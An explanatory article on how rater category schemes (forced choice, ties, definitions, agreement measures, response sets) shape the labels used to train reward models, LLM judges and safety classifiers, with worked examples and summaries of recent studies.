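# Rater category schemes and the correctness of labels in human feedback for AI systems

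## What raters are asked and what becomes of their labels

Companies that build AI systems employ people, called raters or annotators in research papers, to judge what those systems produce. A rater reads a model's reply and records a judgement, such as that the reply is harmful, that it contains a hallucination (an invented statement presented as fact), or that it is better than another reply. Developers use these judgements, known as labels, to train new models and test existing ones. The best-known method of training on labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used in training ChatGPT and Claude. Raters usually choose among categories that someone else has written rather than describe a reply in their own words, so anything the categories don't cover goes unrecorded.

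*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons built at the chip maker NVIDIA. The dataset's instructions include an example in which two chatbots answer a question about who won Euro 2024, the European football championship for men's national teams. The first correctly names Spain but places the final in Munich on 13 July, although it was played in Berlin on 14 July. The second gets the city and date right but wrongly names England. A rater in that project would see roughly the following.

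| On the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Who won the Euro 2024? |
| Response 1 | Spain, on 13 July 2024 in Munich |
| Response 2 | England, on 14 July 2024 in Berlin |
| Ratings of each response, from 1 to 5 | Correctness and completeness; coherence and clarity; simple or complex language; length; overall helpfulness |
| Comparison | Response 1 is much better, better or slightly better; Response 2 is slightly better, better or much better; neither response is valid |
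| Reason | One or two sentences |

Wang and colleagues told raters to weigh the overall impact of mistakes rather than count them. Raters should therefore prefer Response 1, although it contains two mistakes and the other response only one, because the user wanted to know the winner.

### The parts of a category scheme

A category scheme is everything that determines what a rater can record: the question, the item to judge, the available answers, and the definitions and rules for choosing among them. The definitions and rules are usually in a separate document called the guideline, which social scientists call a codebook.

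Questions to raters can look alike but call for different judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, raters picked the answer they would prefer to receive. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which a contract worker who rated Google's Gemini described a different task, choosing the response that best fits the guidelines. A rater who dislikes cautious answers can honestly reject one when asked for a preference, but may have to choose it when asked to apply the guidelines. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) explains that raters can act as stand-ins for the designers, as sources of evidence, or as representatives with some authority of their own. The wording of the question often favours one of these roles.

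The unit of rating is the thing that receives the label, which can be a prompt, a reply, a sentence or a whole conversation. Raters in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classification, saw only the user's prompt and judged its harm. Wang and colleagues showed raters the whole conversation but asked them to judge only the last reply. Any choice of unit has drawbacks. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed a researcher who had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The researcher's team chose longer stretches of text because it expected its raters to agree more often, but a remark made three times in one exchange then counted only once. Repetition affects how listeners take a remark, so the team gave up some of what it wanted to measure to get more agreement.

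Raters answer in many formats. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen raters compared long research reports and could choose only Report 1 or Report 2, with an optional note of their confidence. Lambert's course lecture on RLHF, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, like those used by public chatbot leaderboards, with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude. The eight-point scale had no tie, so every rater had to lean one way. All of these formats are forced-choice, meaning that the rater must pick exactly one of the options.

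Raters use category definitions to decide where one answer ends and the next begins. Wang and colleagues define a "mostly correct" reply, their second-highest level, as one that may lack a small amount of information but contains nothing misleading. *Paved with True Intents* set no thresholds for the two categories between clearly safe and clearly harmful, leaving raters to draw those lines themselves.

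Guidelines also include rules for hard cases, which can run to pages. Under the HelpSteer3 guideline, a reply that corrects a false premise in the request should generally win. Small typos may affect the choice only when two replies otherwise look equal. A reply with old information loses points unless it mentions its own date. Because the scale has no option for a tie, raters who consider two replies equal should slightly prefer the shorter one. A slight preference can therefore mean only that one reply was shorter, and nobody could tell this from the label alone.

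According to Lambert, a developer and its data vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task, and the lab normally keeps them private. The few exceptions include the instructions for the HelpSteer datasets and those that OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Public knowledge of how raters work depends heavily on a handful of cases like these.

### From a label to a trained model

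Developers use most comparisons to train a reward model, which can then score any output. Coyne describes the process in four steps. First, raters rank outputs. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then trains the reward model on the result, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust a language model so that its outputs score higher.

The third step needs a way to get from comparisons to scores. Developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

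P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. Suppose that a half-trained reward model gives the Spain answer a score of 2 and the England answer a score of 1. The formula yields 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater would choose Spain 73% of the time. Training changes the scores to make the labels in the dataset more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. This is 0.31 if the rater chose Spain and 1.31 if the rater chose England. A label for England would pull the two scores together almost three times as hard as a label for Spain would push them apart, so one careless label on an item that the model already has right can have a fairly strong effect on training.

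Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measure. The formula also omits the rater's reasons. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces graded answers to a "chosen" and a "rejected" reply before training, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training objective contains the preference label but not the qualities that decided it. The Euro 2024 label alone doesn't show whether the rater preferred the Spain reply for the name, the city or the style. A reward model has to infer that from patterns across many other comparisons.

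The reinforcement learning in the fourth step has a different origin. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the methods of reinforcement learning to control theory, where engineers can often state exactly what success means, such as using the least energy for a given movement. Human preferences have no such exact definition, but the method still needs a single number to maximize, and that number has to come from the labels.

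Labels about harm are usually used instead to train a safety classifier, a model that sorts prompts and replies into safe and unsafe so that a product can block the unsafe ones. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), also from NVIDIA, provides training data for such classifiers. Twelve raters read exchanges between a user and a model and marked each as safe, as needing caution, or as belonging to one or more of twelve hazard categories, such as violence, harassment or criminal planning. They could use an "Other" category for hazards not on the list. Every exchange received at least three ratings, which were reduced to safe or unsafe by majority vote. Raters agreed about 74% of the time.

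The raters had made no mistake, but their vote applied to whole dialogues, and the classifier had to judge prompts and replies separately. A dialogue could be unsafe because of a dangerous request even if the reply was a proper refusal. Ghosh and colleagues therefore kept the human label for prompts and for replies in safe dialogues, but had three language models vote on replies in unsafe dialogues. Classifiers trained on these votes judged replies substantially better than classifiers trained on the dialogue labels.

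Some newer projects bring people in only at the end. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three language models first labelled items from nine older safety datasets, which had used different names for similar violations. Human experts then settled the 12,327 items that remained in dispute. If all three models misapply a category to an item in the same way, that item may never reach a person.

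Labels can also serve as an answer key for testing an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the usual test. Developers collect several human ratings for each item, merge them into one label, and count how often the judge gives the same answer. If the merged label is wrong, a judge that rates the item correctly is marked wrong. A judge that passes then rates outputs that no person has checked, perhaps to filter them or to estimate what share of them is toxic.

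### Gold labels and the combining of ratings

A gold label is the single label that a project treats as the right answer for an item. Experts or the project's designers may set it, or the project may compute it from several ratings. Some researchers call a label computed this way "silver." Projects also use gold labels to check raters. Coyne observes that when the designers set the gold labels, this check rewards raters for judging as the designers would.

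The simplest way to combine ratings is a majority vote, which treats a reply that 51 of 100 raters call harmful the same as one that all 100 call harmful. A team can keep the percentage instead, which Coyne considers better when the aim is to learn the standards of a divided community. Many teams still want one answer. Several of the people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were ambiguous but still needed a single gold label for each.

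Wang and colleagues gave each pair of responses to three to five raters and coded the answers from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). They dropped any pair if one or more raters said both responses were invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings closest to each other, discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged the three and rounded to a whole number.

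In an invented example, five raters score a pair of responses −3, −2, −2, +1 and +2. The three closest ratings are −3, −2 and −2, so the final label is −2, meaning that Response 1 is better. The label does not show that two of the five raters preferred Response 2. If there are three ratings of −1, −1 and +1, the average rounds to zero and the pair becomes a tie, although no rater could have chosen a tie. Wang and colleagues left such pairs out when they trained their reward models.

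### Agreement, reliability and validity

To find out how well raters agree, a project can simply count how often they give the same answer. But two people who click at random will also agree now and then, and if nearly every reply is harmless they will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two raters label the same 100 replies.

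| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Rater 1: not harmful | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater labels 15% of the replies "harmful". By chance, both would say "harmful" on 0.15 × 0.15 of the replies and "not harmful" on 0.85 × 0.85, for a total chance agreement of 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each rater had called half of the replies harmful, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The formula fails when the two raters use only one label between them, because chance agreement is then 1 and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should apply a remembered preference, reports a dash instead of kappa for a question on which its two raters agreed every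 time.

Fleiss' kappa is a variant for more than two raters, and weighted kappa penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones. Any kappa value depends on which ratings are included. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 and attribute it partly to their filtering, which had already removed outlying ratings and contested pairs. In *ReasoningShield* (2025), a project on detecting unsafe reasoning by AI models, three experts began with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 on 50 practice items and discussed their differences until it reached 0.80. Both results are respectable, but neither measures how far new raters would agree using only the guideline.

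Reliability is whether repeated rating gives the same label. One form is agreement between raters, and another is agreement between the same rater's earlier and later labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and favoured the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where choosing at random would give about 50%. Such checks are rare, and Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 among more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language processing. Validity is whether the label captures the target concept, the property that the project set out to record, such as harmfulness or helpfulness. High agreement does not prove validity, since raters can share a misreading.

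Under the opposite rule, raters would count the factual mistakes in each reply and prefer the one with fewer. Every careful rater would then choose England in the Euro 2024 pair. The labels would be perfectly reliable and correct about which reply has fewer mistakes, but wrong about which one better serves someone who wants to know the winner.

Accounts of bad labels mostly attribute them to causes outside the category scheme. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces disagreements over safety labels to slips in carrying out the task, policies that leave a case open, and differences in values. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of trouble: raters who do not follow the instructions, instructions with too little detail, items that contain too little information, judgements that depend on personal values, and raters from the wrong population. The counting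 rule does not fit any of these descriptions well. Its instructions are clear, the rater follows them, the reply contains everything needed, and raters would count the same mistakes whatever their outlook. Harvey and colleagues would treat the problem as a failure of validity, which lies in the scheme.

More training or a second opinion may correct a label when a rater has misapplied a sound scheme, but if the rater has faithfully applied an unsuitable one, more training only makes the same answer more consistent. The central question about category schemes is whether that answer is a wrong label even though the rater did everything right.

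## How the available answers change the recorded judgement

Forced choice requires a rater to pick one answer even when the rater understands the question and finds two answers reasonable. Suppose a chatbot writes "You absolute menace" to a user who has just described a prank, and a rater must decide whether the reply is toxic. Yes and No are both defensible, since the remark could be an insult or a joke. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, distinguishes two causes: ambiguity, when an item comes with too little context to show what the speaker meant, and vagueness, when a broad concept such as "stereotype" is not defined well enough to settle the case.

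Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call the resulting condition rating indeterminacy. They compare forced choice with a format in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, which together form the rater's response set. A Yes/No question allows three response sets (only Yes, only No, or both) but only two forced-choice answers, so a rater who accepts both cannot record that opinion. Adding "Maybe" solves this if the guideline tells raters to choose it whenever they accept both Yes and No. Without that rule, some raters may use "Maybe" for replies they consider mildly toxic.

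### How the same opinions produce opposite labels

Guerdan and colleagues describe the recorded answers to an item with a short formula:

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* lists the share of raters who hold each response set when they judge carefully. E is a table of the chances that a rater who holds one response set reports another by mistake, for example after overlooking one reading of a remark. F is a table of the chances that a rater with a given response set picks each single answer. O lists the share of raters who record each answer, and is the only one of the four that a forced-choice project observes.

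Suppose that nobody makes errors, and that 30% of raters accept only Yes, 30% accept only No and 40% accept both. Everyone in the first two groups has just one answer to give. The result therefore depends on what the remaining 40% do:

share recording Yes = 0.30 + 0.40 × (chance that a rater who accepts both picks Yes)

| Chance that a rater who accepts both picks Yes | Recorded Yes | Recorded No | Majority label |
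|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 60% | No |
| 75% | 60% | 40% | Yes |

Raters hold the same opinions in both rows, but the labels are opposite. A guideline such as "when in doubt, choose Yes" could explain the whole difference. Response sets would have given the same result in both rows, with 70% of raters accepting Yes and 70% accepting No.

Nobody can tell from forced-choice answers alone which answers the raters would accept. A project that records 60% Yes might have the raters in the second row, or it might have a group in which 60% accept only Yes, 40% accept only No and nobody accepts both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many mixtures of opinion fit the same recorded shares when a scheme offers too few answers. Hiring more raters would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not reduce this uncertainty.

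Rater errors make the recorded share harder to interpret. If a tenth of the raters who accept both answers overlook the case for No, the reported response sets become 34% only Yes, 30% only No and 36% both. If raters who report both have a 25% chance of picking Yes when they must choose one answer, the recorded share for Yes rises from 40% to 43%. The project team can't tell whether the three-point rise came from this error, a stronger lean towards Yes or a real difference of opinion.

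The formula also assumes that raters with the same response set choose among those answers in the same way. Guerdan and colleagues accept that this may not hold. If experienced raters lean towards Yes on doubtful items and new ones lean towards No, a change of staff could reverse labels even though both groups find the same answers reasonable.

### Choosing an LLM judge with forced-choice labels

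Developers often pick an LLM judge by checking how closely it matches human labels. Guerdan and colleagues tested this practice with nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. The models rated outputs in both formats, and the researchers repeated each request ten times to see how the answers varied.

The human ratings came from existing datasets and were all forced-choice, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose the negative answer, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values for that share, based on how the models behaved. For each value, they picked the judge that scored best on a standard measure of agreement, then used it to decide which outputs to block and to estimate how many outputs had a given property. Judges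 picked with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges picked with response sets.

This happened because models resolve doubtful cases differently. In the preprint by Guerdan and colleagues, models judged whether news summaries were fluent. When a model gave a negative answer, it would also have accepted the positive one in about 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one agreement measure for this task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

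The 31% is a worst case, and it rests on assumed human response sets. When the assumed share of people who would have accepted both answers was small, some forced-choice measures did almost as well as response sets. The best of them compared the full distribution of human answers with the judge's, rather than comparing majority labels. Forced-choice measures fell further behind response sets once the assumed share reached 20 to 30%. Newer models have replaced the ones in the experiment, so the ranking of particular judges matters little now, but the reason for the misranking would apply to any judge that settles doubtful items differently from people.

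Response sets take raters more work and so cost more to collect. Guerdan and colleagues found a cheaper option for projects that already have forced-choice data. They estimated F from just 100 pairs of ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set, and applied it to the remaining labels. This worked almost as well as having complete response sets.

### Raters who have no settled opinion

A response set is useful if the rater has a fairly stable view of which answers are reasonable. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no such view. The paper draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Adding an "I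 don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers, which suggests that some people pick a substantive answer only because they have to give one.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets with 100-point scales. One of them, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot replies, and some people rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases in which ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to failures such as careless reading and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most raters lack opinions.

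The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of what a rater could have been thinking. They counted the greeting as a non-attitude because it offered no plausible basis for a preference. But a rater might give it 100 for being a good greeting and 10 for containing nothing useful. Another person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. This is close to rating indeterminacy within a single person. The rater may have accepted both readings all along. If so, a response set would have stayed the same even though the single rating changed.

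In PluriHarms, the second dataset, people rated the harmfulness of prompts rather than replies. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings by 100 people on seven pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs, the prompts made equivalent requests in different words, and the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another wording of it. By a broader count, 35.7% of comparisons were inconsistent. That figure is harder to interpret because it included four pairs in which the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other, so some difference in the ratings was correct.

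When the researchers then removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority label for harm flipped on 18.6% of prompts. They also state in their summary that this filter shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale. In the detailed results, however, 13.19 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, with the more consistent half rating harm higher. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

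The filter shows that many of these labels depend on which raters remain in the pool. The inconsistent raters were more lenient as a group, which is evidence against treating inconsistency as noise that averages out. Carelessness does not fully explain the inconsistencies, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persisted among people who passed attention checks.

Filtering may not make the labels more correct. A person who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and someone whose ratings cluster near the top of the scale has little room to vary, so the filter could favour severe raters whether or not they judge well. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6%. A consistency check also can't catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the project meant something broader. Ghafouri and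 colleagues acknowledge this last limit and leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Rating one output at a time or two side by side

Developers sometimes prefer comparisons because people may find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to score each one. But the two formats don't always produce the same ranking. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, psychologists showed in 1971 that people can prefer A to B in a direct comparison and still rate B higher.

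A machine translation study provides a fairly close comparison of the formats. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same translations in three formats. In the first, the translators saw a single translation and marked its errors, and the researchers computed a score from those marks. In the second, they saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in both. In the third and simplest, they saw both translations and only chose the better one or "about the same". The same three people judged each translation in every format.

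| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Agreement was modest in every format, and only side-by-side error marking for German improved it much.

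When translators worked on one translation at a time, two translations tied only if their error scores happened to match. But translators often marked a mistake in one translation and missed the same mistake in the other. For shared errors in the Chinese-to-English pairs, they marked the same words with the same type and severity only 24% of the time, compared with 67% when they worked on the two translations side by side. Some of the quality differences in the one-at-a-time data therefore came from inconsistent marking.

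Song and colleagues collected the one-at-a-time ratings in 2023 and the others in 2024, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. They also chose pairs of translation systems with similar quality, which probably made ties more common than usual. The overall rankings of systems changed little, and all five Chinese-to-English pairs kept the same order in every format. One English-to-German pair reversed when translators only chose the better translation, but the reversed difference was small enough to be due to chance. A team that only wants to rank systems could reasonably use the simplest format, which costs about a third less than one-at-a-time error marking. The format matters more for training on individual labels, because many of those labels changed.

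With an LLM judge, scoring replies separately can produce more ties than comparing them directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found ties in 59.8% of pairs with separate scores, but in only 3.9% with direct comparison. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so replies of different quality often received the same one. Among 3,662 pairs with tied scores but a known better reply, direct comparison nearly always chose one reply and was right 78.5% of the time. Tied scores can thus result from a coarse scale, whereas the translators' error scores were fine enough to separate translations that deserved to tie.

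### Ties and pairs of bad replies

Some schemes rule out ties. An instruction for LLM judges in *CARE* (2026) allows scores of 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, where 0 means that Response A is far superior and 6 means that Response B is. The scale omits 3, which would have been the tie, so if the replies are very close, the judge must choose 2 or 4 ("slightly better"). As under the HelpSteer3 guideline, a recorded slight preference may then come from a pair with no real difference.

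*GenArena* (2026), a study of generated images, offers a practical argument for removing the tie option. On pairs where people saw a clear winner, an LLM judge that could declare a tie did so nearly 40% of the time. The judge chose the right winner on 54.9% of these pairs with a tie option and 83.9% without one. The researchers attribute the ties to a kind of laziness.

This result leaves out the pairs that people considered tied, on which a forced choice is always wrong. If a judge with a tie option recognised all of these pairs, it would overtake the forced-choice judge once they made up about 22% of the data. If it recognised only some, the share would have to be higher. The better format therefore depends on the share of tied pairs as well as on the judge.

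Even when models have the same answer options as people, they can use the tie option very differently. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people declared ties in 14 to 18% of 13,952 comparisons, depending on the aspect of the argument being judged, while a language model's rate reached 74% under one type of prompt. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn exchanges ties. In 1,102 cases it picked the reply that people had rejected, compared with 817 for a method that checked replies for key pieces of information.

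It isn't obvious what a tie means. On public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous replies and say which is better. The usual rating systems treat a tie as evidence that the two models are equally good, and move their scores closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of votes in which 30 to 40% were ties. Leaving scores unchanged after ties generally improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by 1 to 3% in relative terms. Dropping the same number of votes at random brought no such gain.

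Tang and colleagues suspected that ties often result from the question, since two models of very different ability can both add two and two. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 user queries. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Ties were only slightly less common between models with distant scores than between models with close scores.

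*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), by contrast, found that ties in Chatbot Arena votes were more common between closely matched models. The median pair of models tied 11.4% of the time, compared with 21.1% among pairs with nearly even records. The two studies' overall tie rates suggest that they may be counting different things. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* counts votes that both replies are bad as ties, and an analysis that left those votes out would have fewer ties and perhaps a different pattern.

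How a project handles ties also affects the result. Suppose Model A wins 450 votes, Model B wins 350 and 200 are ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compares three ways to count the ties, which would give Model A the following shares.

| Treatment of ties | Model A's share |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 56.25% |
| Give each model half a vote | 55% |
| Count them against Model A | 45% |

The first two treatments are ordinary practice, while the third is a deliberately pessimistic check. Leaving ties out makes the difference between models look larger and easier to detect.

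A tie between two excellent replies is also very different from a tie between two useless ones. Wang and colleagues reserve the answer "neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless, in which both replies should score only 1 or 2 out of 5 for overall helpfulness. Raters must still state a preference if both replies are flawed but do what the user asked without a critical error.

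When both replies are bad and the rater has no option to say so, they have to choose the less bad one, and the reward model receives the same kind of label as it would if both were good. The Bradley–Terry formula can't correct this because it uses only the difference between the two scores. A tie would push the scores together without showing whether both should be high or low. Rating each reply separately can preserve that information if the developer uses the ratings in training.

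### What raters see on the screen

The order in which a scheme asks its questions can affect what raters have in mind when they choose, even if the available answers stay the same. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, raters listened to two recordings and either chose one or answered "both good" or "both bad". The screen locked this answer before showing six detailed questions about the same recordings. The researchers wanted to record an immediate impression and keep raters from adjusting it to fit their later answers. Since every rater followed this order, the study doesn't show how much the lock changed their answers.

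Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran controlled experiments on a related question. Raters compared short clips of a car moving around a grid. The car lost one point per move and gained one for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. A rater could prefer the clip in which the car had scored more points by the end of the clip, or the one in which it made better decisions.

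These standards can conflict. For example, two clips might each show three moves from the same starting place. In one, the car collects a coin while driving away from the goal, for a total of −2. In the other, it drives straight towards the goal but doesn't reach it, for a total of −3. The first clip has more points, but its car is now six moves further from the goal than the other car, so it will finish five points behind even after counting the coin. A rater who wants the car to score well can honestly choose either clip, depending on whether the question seems to be about the points so far or the quality of the driving.

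Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to move raters towards one standard or the other while keeping the game's scoring rules the same. Showing them the relevant calculation for each clip worked well for both standards, and so did training them beforehand. Changing only the question also moved the answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some standards and settings. In a follow-up with a new game, however, raters trained in one of the standards showed no sign of applying it, perhaps because the task had become too tiring.

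Judging car clips is different from judging chatbot replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most RLHF for language models deals with single replies, where these two standards largely coincide. They expect the difference to matter more when raters judge a long series of decisions, since a rater could then reward either a good result so far or a sensible course of action.

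## How definitions and borders between categories decide the label

Even with a good set of answers, raters need to know what each answer covers. If two projects define non-violent crime differently, their raters can give opposite Yes or No labels when asked whether the same conversation involves it.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. Both work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells AI moderation tools, so they have a commercial interest in the detailed definitions and automated labelling they recommend. They took 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing whether AI models refuse, and had one language model, GPT-5.4, label every conversation under six definitions of each category.

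Four of the definitions came from published schemes: OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard 3, the AILuminate benchmark and AEGIS, the forerunner of AEGIS2.0. Berlin and Swanda wrote the other two, a single paragraph and a long document they call a constitution, which contains required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on hard cases. Their constitution for harassment runs to more than 300 lines.

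For non-violent crime, switching from one definition to another changed the label on 20.9% to 58.7% of the 392 conversations, depending on the pair of definitions. For hate speech, the range was 0.3% to 2.0%, or one to eight conversations. Harassment fell in between. GPT-5.4 might label a few borderline conversations differently on a second run, but this is unlikely to explain many of the changes for non-violent crime.

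### Broad and narrow categories

Berlin and Swanda attribute the contrast to the breadth of the categories. All the hate speech definitions share a core idea, hostility towards people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability, which fits in one sentence. Non-violent crime could include copyright infringement, drug manufacture, hacking and much else, and a paragraph is too short to settle which of these belong.

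The published definitions differ even on simple cases. Read literally, three of them would treat the following invented examples like this.

| Text | OpenAI | Llama Guard 3 | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user admits to shoplifting years ago | No, because it gives no advice on committing a crime | No, because it doesn't enable, encourage or endorse a crime | Yes, because confessions count |
| Instructions for making an unlicensed gun | Probably no, because content about procuring a weapon is excluded | Yes, as a weapons crime | Yes, as an illegal weapon |
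| A cocktail recipe | No | No | Yes, because it helps people consume a regulated substance, and the list of substances includes alcohol |

AEGIS has no category called non-violent crime, so Berlin and Swanda combined its definitions of criminal planning, regulated substances and illegal weapons to get something comparable. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from matching categories that were not meant to be equivalent. Anyone who merges datasets from several sources has to make similar matches.

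The low figure for hate speech is weaker evidence than it seems, because HarmBench has no hate speech category and so few of its conversations involve possible hate speech. If 380 of the 392 were plainly about something else, two very different definitions would still produce the same label for those 380, or 97% of the total. The definitions do differ on borderline cases. AEGIS includes insults and distasteful content, for example, and Cisco's paragraph adds hostility based on socioeconomic class. A collection with more hateful messages would probably show larger differences.

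The label for a text just outside a category also depends on the scheme's other categories. OpenAI's definition of hate speech excludes hatred of unprotected groups (its example is chess players) and assigns it to harassment. AILuminate has no separate harassment category, and its definition of hate allows responses that demean people for their profession or politics. A tirade against chess players would therefore be harassment under OpenAI's scheme and acceptable under AILuminate's, though neither would label it hate speech.

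### What a longer definition can settle

Cisco's one-paragraph definitions summarise its constitutions, but the two versions led to substantially different labels for harassment and non-violent crime. The definitions left out the constitutions' rulings on hard cases, so GPT-5.4 had to decide those cases without them.

Berlin and Swanda tested whether more detail increases agreement by having six language models label real ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection with both versions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations when they used the paragraph on harassment, and in 1.0 when they used the constitution. For non-violent crime, the rate fell from 10.1 to 1.6. The constitutions covered cases that the paragraphs had left open. For example, abuse of a fictional character and insults to the chatbot itself do not count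 as harassment under the constitution.

Such exclusions also make the category smaller, which reduces the opportunities to disagree. In the extreme case, a definition that no conversation could meet would produce perfect agreement. Under the harassment constitution, readers are to flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and in one sample only 16 conversations qualified. Berlin and Swanda report plain disagreement rates rather than kappa, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from clearer rules and how much from a narrower category.

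Even with the constitutions, the three strongest models disagreed on 191 cases. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample and judged most of them truly ambiguous, because the models had relied on different passages of the same document. One user asked how people smoke methamphetamine. GPT-5.4 treated this as seeking help with drug use, while Opus 4.6 treated it as a request for information. The constitution accepts a similar question about how people pirate software, but methamphetamine is more dangerous. A person could settle the case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, and the constitution gave no usable rule for that. Berlin and Swanda use disagreements like this to find passages that need rewriting.

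### When neighbouring categories compete

Four people at Cisco also labelled the HarmBench conversations using the full constitutions. A conversation could belong to several categories, and the raters were supposed to consider each category separately. Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models about intent. They found that people often filed a conversation under one category and left out others that also applied, for example marking it as financial harm but not as non-violent crime.

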